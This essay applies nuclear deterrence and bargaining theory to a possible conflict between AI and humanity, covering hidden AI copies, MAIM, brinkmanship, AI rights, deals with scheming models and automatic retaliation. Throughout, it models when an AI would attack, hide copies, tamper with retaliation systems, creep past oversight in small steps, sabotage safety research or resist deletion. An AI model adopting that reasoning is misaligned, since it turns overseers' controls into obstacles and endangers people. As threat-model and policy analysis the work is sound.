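### Could humanity strike back?

Wohlstetter argued that to deter an attack, a country's forces must be able to survive it, receive an order to retaliate, reach their targets, get past the enemy's defences, and do enough damage despite its precautions. An AI could interfere with the order as well as the weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Humans facing an AI might discover only when they tried to retaliate that their second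 strike didn't work.

Automatic retaliation would remove the need for an order. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", to automate launch decisions, and Rendall and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that every nuclear power would keep such decisions in human hands. A similar system aimed at an AI would be vulnerable because it would be software, and the AI would probably be better than anyone at tampering with software.

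Humanity might also deter an AI without doing anything. *Lessons from the Cold War*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts MAD, in which the victim has to retaliate, with the situation of an AI that depends physically on human labour. That AI would ruin itself by killing everyone, so no human would have to survive or order a retaliation, and surprise wouldn't help the AI. As long as the dependence lasts, the AI has almost no chance of escaping the damage, so π in Tan's formula stays close to zero.

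The essay suggests controlling who makes and uses AI chips, and building data centres that can't operate without human intervention. If an AI relied on such data centres, it would shut itself down by exterminating humanity. This is a better second strike than submarines could provide, but it wouldn't deter a takeover in which the AI forced people to keep the data centres running.

An AI planning to attack would also have to consider third parties. Korhonen suspects that an aggressive civilisation might face the most danger from its relatives, such as its distant colonies, because they need the same habitats and can see what it is willing to do. The closest equivalent for an AI would be other AI systems, which need the same chips and electricity. They might help humans against an aggressor, or use the war to take its hardware. A swarm of identical copies with no AI rivals would not have this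 problem.

### Counting the other side's weapons

The superpowers could count each other's missiles and planes, at least roughly, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count. A country can also announce how many submarines it has without saying where they are, and its rival can watch it build them, whereas nobody would see an AI make a hidden copy of itself. An AI could prove its reach by briefly switching something off in twenty countries, but humans would probably treat the demonstration as the start of a war.

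Uncertainty about an opponent's strength can sometimes prevent an attack. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and wrongly concludes that his war galleon is safe. He adds that an advanced civilisation might imitate a weak one to lure hostile neighbours into revealing themselves. Humans can do the same to an AI. Developers already test models in artificial environments, so an AI that found a badly defended power grid would have to consider that it might be a test, and this could deter an attack even if the grid were real.

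Uncertainty about who attacked is more dangerous. A nuclear missile's track usually shows where it came from, but a failed grid could be the work of an AI, a criminal gang, a hostile government or a careless engineer. As in the RAND exercise, humans might be unable to organise a response until they knew which. An AI that expected people to blame someone else would have much less reason to fear retaliation. The AI could also misread events. If several of its copies disappeared in one night, it might not know whether humans were hunting them or a hosting company had deleted unpaid accounts.

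A threat to punish an attacker also implies a promise to spare anyone who doesn't attack. During the Cold War this promise was easy to keep, because each government knew whether it had launched anything. If humans instead responded to one AI system's attack by shutting down every system, a peaceful system would gain little from staying peaceful, since its own behaviour wouldn't determine whether it survived.

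### What humans could hold hostage

Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening cities, and strategists have argued that threatening a few may be enough. Korhonen cites a proposal that the ability to hit any ten cities would deter both the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities held 24.5 million people, about 7.9 percent of the population, and other writers have suggested that the threat of a million deaths would be enough. He concludes that a threat to destroy between 1 and 10 percent of what a civilisation has is a credible deterrent, though he admits the estimate is rough.

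That rule probably doesn't work for an AI, which may have no cities and could replace lost copies as soon as it found more chips. Losing a few of the factories that make the most advanced chips could hurt it far more, even if they were a tiny fraction of its total hardware. These factories are probably the closest thing humans have to a hostage. But humans need them too, and an AI that was learning to build its own would need them less each year.

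Kluth thinks the nuclear metaphors stop working when AI is one of the players, because it doesn't share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. But an AI may not need that instinct, since almost any goal that requires working machines would give it a reason to avoid losing them. Even so, as the earlier calculations about shutdown showed, an AI with such a goal may accept ruin if it expects peace to be just as bad.

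Tan's formula can be extended to include this, although the extension isn't his. Suppose that an AI which waits has a chance s of suffering the same loss D anyway, because humans switch it off. The prize then has to be worth more than

(I + (1 − π − s)D) / π.

With I = 0, D = 100 and an even chance of disarming humanity, an AI that is safe in peacetime needs a prize of 100 to justify attacking. If it has a 30 percent chance of being switched off in peacetime, it needs only 40, and at 50 percent it needs no prize. Threatening something worse than deletion could solve this only if humans could spare AI systems that behaved peacefully.

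Tan finds a more extreme version of this effect in a race between two developers of advanced AI. The winner takes the whole prize, but if its system is misaligned, the disaster ruins both developers, so a developer can't protect itself by waiting. Because the expected loss is the same for the leader and the follower, it doesn't affect which role a developer chooses. A developer moves first if the prize is worth more than I/π, so when I is zero, any prize is enough, however terrible the disaster. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which developers go ahead despite an expected loss. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* presents the argument to a policy audience and concludes that mutual destruction has become a baseline condition of the race.

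This result is about rival developers, so it doesn't show that an AI facing humanity would ignore the danger of ruin. Tan uses the nuclear formula only as a contrast, because in his race there is no second strike and holding back doesn't prevent the disaster. In a standoff between AI and humanity, the disaster comes mainly from fighting, so both sides can avoid it by holding back. Tan also acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable even between developers, if they choose before the race begins and the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. His own model assumes that the rival is already racing.

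### Threats that leave something to chance

Humans might threaten to shut down the world's power grids and networks if an AI attacked. A shutdown would kill millions or billions of people, so an AI that had only taken over a few companies might reasonably doubt that humans would go through with it. The threat would be easy to believe if the AI had already begun to kill everyone.

Nuclear strategists had a similar problem. Jervis reports the common view that a threat of all-out retaliation is credible only as a response to an all-out attack. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", which War Room, a journal of the US Army War College, traces to an internal RAND paper of 1959. A government that would never choose a nuclear war can still do things that make one more likely, and its opponent may back down to reduce the danger. Kluth recalls Schelling's picture of two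 enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, where either can raise the risk of a fire even though neither can credibly threaten to deliberately start one that would kill them both.

Suppose a country would lose 100 in a war and 5 by backing down. It wouldn't choose the war, but it should accept a 4 percent chance of one if that is the only way to avoid backing down. If its opponent will accept only a 2 percent chance, the opponent backs down first. Robert Powell modeled this kind of brinkmanship as formal games.

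Political leaders might not behave so coolly. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling wrote a study that reached President Kennedy and treated limited nuclear strikes as a way to bargain, with the destruction of the target almost irrelevant. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* questions this logic, since the Soviets might have bargained with selective strikes of their own, as Schelling suggested, or might simply have started a full-scale war.

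Humans could create a similar risk for an AI by letting many governments and companies disconnect parts of the network on their own judgement. The AI could then never rule out that a small provocation would set off a chain of shutdowns nobody intended. This threat is more credible than a threat to wreck civilisation deliberately, because nobody has to decide to carry it out. But the same arrangement could cause a disastrous shutdown when no AI had done anything wrong.

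The side with more to lose by backing down has reason to take the greater risk. If humans demanded that an AI submit to deletion, backing down might be as bad for it as losing a war, so it should accept almost any danger. Humans who would lose only a useful product would have good reason to give way. If the AI instead demanded control of the world's power stations, humans would have little left to lose. Brinkmanship therefore tends to favour whichever side is defending its existence, and an AI might see itself in that position much more often than humans do.

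Schelling's method also requires that both sides can reduce the danger once one of them gives in, since otherwise neither has a reason to concede. Moscow and Washington could order their forces to stand down. But a loose collection of AI systems might be unable to call off what some of its members had started, and humans might be unable to get a dozen frightened governments to stop fighting.

Deterring total war can still leave room for smaller attacks. Jervis cites Glenn Snyder's "stability-instability paradox", the idea that a nuclear stalemate may prevent nuclear war while making lower levels of violence easier. An AI could exploit this by expanding in small steps. Neither one more rented server nor one more official relying on the AI's advice would ever justify a global blackout. Humans might eventually lose control without ever becoming willing to carry out the threat.

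### Deterrence between states racing to build AI

The best-known attempt to apply MAD to AI has governments on both sides. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI leads its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to make such a bid. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks. According to Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, they could go on to attack power and cooling, and in extreme cases physically destroy data centres.

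Despite its name, MAIM works quite differently from MAD. A nuclear second strike punishes a whole country after it attacks, whereas sabotage under MAIM targets a project before the rival gains its advantage. This makes the sabotage closer to a disarming first strike that everyone has announced in advance.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be clear enough to deter anyone. Maginative notes that AI research is software-based and decentralised, so it is harder to monitor than a nuclear arsenal and could continue in secret after an attack. Longterm Wiki lists related objections from researchers at several institutes, including that nobody knows which step towards superintelligence should trigger sabotage, and that sabotage could escalate. A government that doesn't know which step would trigger an attack may take that step by accident, or expect an attack whatever it does.

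Another objection is that the attack might fail or never come. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. The United States and China could bomb each other's data centres, but both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues concede that a state might take the risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the dangers of a race, but they think carefully designed deterrence might help to avoid one.

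Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. In their view, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments can only choose whether to make the situation more stable. This argument is persuasive about motives, but it doesn't answer the objection that a state willing to sabotage its rival might be unable to do so reliably.

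MAIM might prevent a dangerous AI from existing, but it would do little to deter one that already did. A government has a population and an economy to protect, and it can avoid sabotage by halting its project. An AI inside that project may be unable to avoid the attack by behaving well if its growing abilities are what alarm the rival state, so it has a reason to move copies elsewhere before the sabotage begins. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a rogue AI that copies itself across data centres. States' plans for attacking one another's data centres might still be useful against such an AI, but only while it depended on sites that they could find.

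### The phase that might be stable

Mutual deterrence between AI and humanity would depend on whether the AI could survive a human first strike and whether it could survive without humans, both of which are likely to change.

| Phase | Could the AI survive a human first strike? | Would killing everyone ruin the AI? | Who has reason to strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies on known machines | No | Yes | Humans, and an AI that expects shutdown |
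| Hidden copies, still dependent on people | Probably | Yes | Neither, if both understand the situation |
| Hidden copies, nearly self-sufficient | Probably | Less each year | Humans, before the dependence ends |
| Self-sufficient | Probably | Only if the fighting does | The AI, if it wants what humans have |

The second phase most closely resembles mutually assured destruction. Humans can't be confident of finding every copy of the AI, and the AI can't kill humans without losing the labour it needs. Even then, peace would rest on demanding assumptions. The hidden copies would have to be able to retaliate, humans would have to know they existed, and both sides would have to tolerate that. The AI would also have to know how much it needed people and expect them to mostly leave it alone.

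Accidents would threaten such a peace too. Rendall and colleagues consider it statistically almost certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. If a standoff had a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 63 percent chance of doing so within a century.

Deterrence probably wouldn't last that long, because as the AI became more self-sufficient, it would be more likely to escape serious damage and would have less to lose. Suppose that at first the AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone without suffering serious damage, and would otherwise lose 100. By Tan's formula, it would need a prize of 900 to justify attacking. Once it has robots that can do most of the work, its chance of escaping serious damage might rise to 90 percent and the loss it risks might fall to 10. It would then need a prize of only about 1, so humans would have lost nearly all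 their protection even if they had kept all their weapons.

The superpowers' arsenals grew, but neither side expected the other to become immune to retaliation on a foreseeable schedule. The AI would have a good reason to keep the peace until it became immune, while humans would be tempted to start a preventive war before then, which the AI's hidden copies would make very dangerous.

Nobody knows how long the stable phase would last. Cotra thinks AI will probably be self-sufficient by early 2036. If that's right, the phase could end within ten years of beginning, or might never begin, because AI systems might not have a secure second strike by then. On Lee's median forecast of 50 years, it could last for decades. Either way, it would be hard to tell when the phase was about to end, because people would still be doing part of the work when they had to judge whether machines could manage without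 them.

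## What the risk of mutual ruin implies for restraint

Mutual deterrence between AI and humanity might last only a few years, and an accident or a misjudgment of the other side's strength could end it sooner. Goldstein proposes several ways to make war less likely. Some address the causes of war he identifies, and others work differently, for example by increasing the benefits of peace. Other writers have added more, and nearly all of the proposals assume that the AI would lose something by fighting.

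### Measuring what AI can do

Goldstein recommends wargames involving AI, tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, and more research into how models work internally. He also wants AI systems to analyse evidence roughly as people do, so that both sides would be more likely to agree on each side's chances of winning.

A deal is possible even if the two sides disagree somewhat about who would win. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything, their estimates of their own chances can add up to as much as 125 percent. Suppose humans are certain of winning and the AI puts its own chance at 40 percent, for a total of 140 percent. Tests that lowered human confidence to 80 percent would make room for a deal, even though the total, 120 percent, would still be too optimistic.

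But tests of an AI mostly inform humans, so the AI still has reason to bluff or to hide what it can do. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* draws on Powell's work to suggest that humans could partly address this by promising beforehand how they will treat whatever the AI reveals. The AI would have to believe that promise, so better tests can't remove the need for trust.

Measuring d, the share a war would destroy, would also help. An AI that wrongly thinks it can run chip factories alone may start a war that ruins it. Letting it try to run them would be the most convincing way to correct the mistake, but would also teach it how to manage without people. Estimating how many workers each stage of production needs would be safer, though less persuasive.

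### Slowing the growth of AI's power

Goldstein suggests preventing sudden shifts in power by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. The two-round example of preventive war shows how a limit could work. In that example, the AI side's chance of winning rose from 10 to 90 percent, and humans attacked first if war would destroy a fifth of everything. If a cap kept the AI side's chance in the second round at 45 percent or less, humans would do at least as well by waiting, even if they got the worst terms they would accept in that round. If war would destroy only a tenth, the cap would have to be about 31 percent.

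Slower growth also gives the declining side more time to respond. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift in power leaves a declining state less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival.

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. These commitments would improve measurement, but a slower pace still depended on others agreeing to it. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never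 to "stifle" AI.

A company that slows down alone may only ensure that a rival builds the most powerful system. Amodei's second and third steps address this problem, but they are the hardest to carry out because each participant must be able to check that the others are slowing down.

A cap could also provoke the war it was meant to prevent. In Saklakov's model, suppose an AI has a 60 percent chance of winning now and will have a 90 percent chance in 20 periods. With a shutdown risk of 1 percent per period and no other cost of attacking, the AI values waiting at about 76 and attacking now at about 59. If humans announce a cap that will hold its chance at 60 percent, it can no longer gain better odds by waiting. It values complying forever at only about 50, so it attacks at once. A cap is much safer if it starts while the AI's chance of winning is still low.

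### Trade and legal rights

The simplest right to offer an AI is a right not to be harmed, such as protection from deletion. Salib and Goldstein test this by changing their one-round game. Humans can now exploit the AI instead of attacking it, making it work mostly for them without destroying it. The AI can attack or obey. The AI's payoff is listed first.

| | Humans exploit | Humans leave the AI alone |
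|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An exploited AI gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans get more by exploiting an obedient AI than by leaving it alone, so this outcome is stable. But the peace depends on exploitation, because if humans left the AI alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

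The deal is also fragile. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, and humans share that amount with an obedient AI. No division works, because humans have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from attacking, which leaves them with less than the 3,000 they would get by not exploiting it. Salib and Goldstein add that the AI would doubt the promise anyway, since every improvement in its treatment leaves humans with less, and humans could change the law later.

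One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time to use for its own goals. Both sides would gain, and a court could enforce the deal because it would be small enough that the court would survive a breach.

In the repeated game, each sale is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all future trade. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, so trade is worth more than attacking if it continues for at least that many sales.

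Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each side multiplies the value of the next round by 0.99, as in Saklakov's model, even endless trade is worth only 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300, far short of 5,000. To exceed 5,000, the discount factor has to be above 0.9994 per round. That may not be hard to achieve. With one sale a day, even an AI that discounted the future by almost 20 percent a year would prefer trade.

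Distrust has the same effect as impatience. Suppose the AI doesn't discount future gains but thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance in each round that humans will end the arrangement, after which it would get nothing. Its expected gain from trade is only 3,000, so it would do better to attack. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows why rights that people might soon withdraw would offer little protection.

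Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights early, while humans can still control them easily. Humans would then be giving something up for little in return, which would signal that they intend to cooperate later. Salib and Goldstein aren't very worried that the decision would be permanent, because they expect people to revoke the rights after a failed takeover or a similar disaster. But an AI can rely less on rights that are easier to revoke.

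Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, none of these people expected their trading partners to become vastly stronger than them within a few years.

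#### Would trade make the AI too strong?

An AI that can earn money can also buy computing power, influence or weapons. Critics worry that people would welcome the prosperity until the AI no longer needed them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could help a moderately powerful AI become a high-power one, which humans would have no hope of defeating.

They reply that without rights, war with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain, so the worst rights can do is delay it. They would also attach duties to the rights: an AI would have to disclose how it used computing power, and it could not buy weapons or improve itself without human oversight. If it broke these rules, it could lose money or permission to trade, a threat that would mean little to an AI that expected to be deleted whatever it did.

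Even so, a delay can do great harm. Suppose humans have a 60 percent chance of winning a war now but would have no chance later. If we ignore the damage from the war itself, granting AIs rights improves humans' chance of avoiding defeat only if the resulting peace has more than a 60 percent chance of lasting. The argument that rights can only help depends heavily on war being almost certain without them, and that near-certainty follows from the prisoner's dilemma Salib and Goldstein chose as their model.

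#### Territory and votes

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a state with its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Its border would be a natural line for both sides to respect, and its data centres would give the AI something to lose. But the territory could also give the AI the secure base that Karnofsky thinks it would need to defeat humanity, and the AI would have less to lose from an attack there if it had copies elsewhere.

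Another of his suggestions relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. Humans could make AI systems citizens of existing democracies or help them found a democracy of their own. But it would be hard to share votes with citizens who can copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, but they think a right to reproduce would make humans less safe, because copies of an AI could quickly outnumber humans.

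### Deals with misaligned AI

Humans may be able to offer a better deal to a weak AI than to a strong one. Redwood Research considers "early schemers", AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining much control over the future. In one scenario, such a system can't find a promising way to take over, so it sabotages safety research. Nine months later the developer deploys a more capable misaligned model, and this eventually leads to a takeover. The first system gains nothing from the takeover unless its successor shares its goals or chooses to reward it.

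A deal would offer the first system a better prospect. Humans would donate to a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. In return, the system would show that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage, and reveal security holes and any secret signals it used to collude with other copies. It could spend the money on a cause it cared about or on more computing time, provided it did no harm. Most of the money would probably stay invested until society was stable and people could check whether the system had kept to the deal. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* also recommends offering AI systems alternatives to working for humans.

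The AI can accept a deal without being sure that humans will keep it. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of taking everything by force, and humans promise it 5 percent of future resources if it doesn't try. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they will keep the promise, and it values resources in proportion to their amount, the promise is worth 1.5 percent of the total to it, so it accepts. An AI with the same distrust but a 40 percent chance of taking over would reject even a promise of everything, which would be worth only 30 percent to it.

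Humans could gain a lot from the trade too. If the early system's help cut the chance of a later takeover from 40 to 30 percent, and in return humans gave it 5 percent of whatever they kept, they could expect to end up with 66.5 percent of resources, compared with 60 percent without a deal.

#### Why would either side believe the other?

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AI systems cannot easily judge human promises, because people control so much of what the systems see and remember. Someone could stage a negotiation to find out which models were misaligned. A foundation independent of the AI company would help, because the AI would mainly have to trust the foundation's trustees. Humans could also build a record of keeping smaller promises, and pay a model at once when they could immediately confirm that it had helped.

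Humans can check whether a security hole is real, but can't easily tell whether the AI has stopped every form of sabotage. Redwood Research hopes that later tools will reveal what the AI was trying to do. Until then, the deal gives the AI a reason to want humans to stay in control, since a different AI might not honour the payment.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also notes that an AI company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future. One reader of the post thought governments would strongly disapprove of private negotiations with a system known to be misaligned. If progress is very fast, AIs may quickly go from being controllable without a deal to being too strong to win over with one. The post recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon.

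Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes such offers as a third line of defence if people fail both to give a model the right goals and to control it. Such offers might also give a weaker system a reason to help humans against a stronger one. They would do much less to restrain a strong AI that had already decided to fight.

### Keeping people necessary

If an AI would ruin itself by killing everyone, one response is to preserve its dependence on humans. Salib and Goldstein suggest a legal duty that would stop AI systems from improving at certain tasks that the systems value and humans still do more efficiently. A government could also require human workers at particular stages of chip production or power generation.

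Commercial pressure works against keeping AI dependent on people. Suppose automation would save a chipmaker $1 billion a year. The company has a strong reason to automate, since its decision alone barely changes how much AI depends on people. Every other company in the supply chain has a similar incentive, and together they could remove a protection worth far more to humanity than the savings. A rule against such automation in one country might only move it abroad.

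The rule wouldn't have to cover the whole economy, because chip production stops if any essential stage stops. A rule covering only a few stages would be cheaper and easier to monitor. But the fewer essential workers there were, the more easily an AI could coerce or bribe them. Requiring more workers would make that harder, but it would also cost more and give companies a greater incentive to evade the rule.

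Salib and Goldstein think people might stay useful even without such rules, since a far more capable AI could still save its scarcest resource by hiring them. This argument holds if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live. But an AI short of energy might prefer to take people's energy and let them starve. Nobody can predict with much confidence which resource will be scarcest.

### Retaliation that nobody has to order

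Automatic retaliation would remove an AI's doubts about whether surviving humans would carry out a threat that also harmed them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system that would cripple production of the most advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. They expect this to hurt the AI much more than humans, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. They may underestimate the harm to humans, since some of the same factories also make processors for phones and servers.

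The Soviet Dead Hand, also known as Perimeter, entered service in the mid-1980s. Most accounts describe it as only partly automatic. Once leaders activated it in a crisis, it would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a small group of officers in a protected bunker could launch the missiles.

The Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could hardly have deterred the United States. One explanation is that it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders themselves. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they had less reason to launch missiles in response to an uncertain warning.

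In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. A machine that retaliated on that signal alone could have started a nuclear war. Perimeter guarded against this kind of error by requiring actual explosions, but a war with AI might not begin with anything so unmistakable. A damaged cable could look like an attack on communications, and an AI might be able to fake the signals.

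Suppose an automatic retaliation system reduced the yearly chance of an AI attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, but had a 1 percent chance each year of going off by mistake. It would be worth having only if a mistake did less harm than an attack. A system that destroyed chip factories could pass this test, but one that shut down the world's electricity might not. Automatic retaliation is therefore easier to justify if it destroys something the AI needs and people can live without.

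Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing "price lists" of what each side would lose for an attack. An AI that destroyed a city, for example, might lose a particular cluster of computers. Announcing limited penalties could keep a war from growing, but an AI with copies elsewhere might be willing to lose the cluster in order to destroy the city.

### Extortion and surrender

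Fear of ruin can prevent war, but one side can also use that fear to extract concessions from the other. The next table shows how much an AI with a 30 percent chance of winning could demand under the bargaining model.

| Share the war would destroy | What the AI expects from war | The most humans would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 of the total | 0.44 of the total |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.86 |

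As war becomes more destructive, humans would give up more to avoid it, even though their chance of winning stays at 70 percent. But the AI's threat to fight becomes less believable. If the AI has a tenth of the resources in peace, it would gain from fighting in the first two rows but be worse off in the third.

An AI could make even the third threat believable by setting up sabotage that would begin automatically if humans refused its demands. Humans might use the same method to deter the AI. Both sides might be safer if they agreed not to build such systems, but humans would have trouble checking whether the AI had hidden one.

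Giving in can also weaken humans' position in the next dispute, because an AI that gains a few data centres can use them to become stronger and then ask for more. Humans therefore have reason to refuse small demands that would increase its power, even when granting them would do little immediate harm.

Humans can use extortion too, since a company that may delete an AI at any time can demand almost anything from it. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich Jewish merchants because it could extort their wealth. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones. A right to trade is worth little to a trader who is always under threat, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to sue people who harm them.

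If humans believed that any war would destroy them, they might surrender without fighting, so an AI would have a reason to exaggerate its strength and the damage a war would cause. Some Western opponents of nuclear weapons used the slogan "better red than dead", and they could at least hope that communist rule would end one day. People who surrendered to an AI might never regain control if it later became self-sufficient.

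Humans considering surrender would also have to judge the AI's intentions before giving up their ability to resist. An AI that believed it couldn't win would face a similar choice, and Redwood Research's proposal depends on the AI coming forward rather than hiding.

### Not building it

Some people think the only reliable form of restraint is not to build AI that could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This position doesn't depend on whether victory would be Pyrrhic, which is its main advantage over the other proposals. If an AI is almost certain to win a war that would destroy almost nothing, it stands to gain nearly everything by fighting. Humans then can't offer it a better deal, and retaliation they can't carry out won't deter it.

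Salib and Goldstein largely accept this point about high-power systems. If the first AI considered for rights were that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." They say a law against creating dangerous AI until alignment methods can make it safe might be wise, if feasible. They turn to rights because they see political, practical and international barriers to such a law, and want to know what could help if people build these systems anyway.

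A ban would be hard to enforce on governments that fear falling behind, and it would do nothing about dangerous systems that already existed. One of those might attack if it learned that humans intended to remove it. But a cap on AI would also require governments to detect secret projects and agree on limits, so the difficulty of enforcement isn't a reason to prefer a cap to a ban.

Supporters of a ban can also support the other measures. Deals with existing systems could reveal dangers that persuade governments to stop, and outside evaluators could help enforce that decision. Rights and trade are harder to combine with a ban, because they would give companies and AI systems money to spend on opposing it. If people let AI keep growing stronger in the hope that trade or deterrence will keep it peaceful, they are relying on it to still need or fear them once it is much more capable than they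 are.
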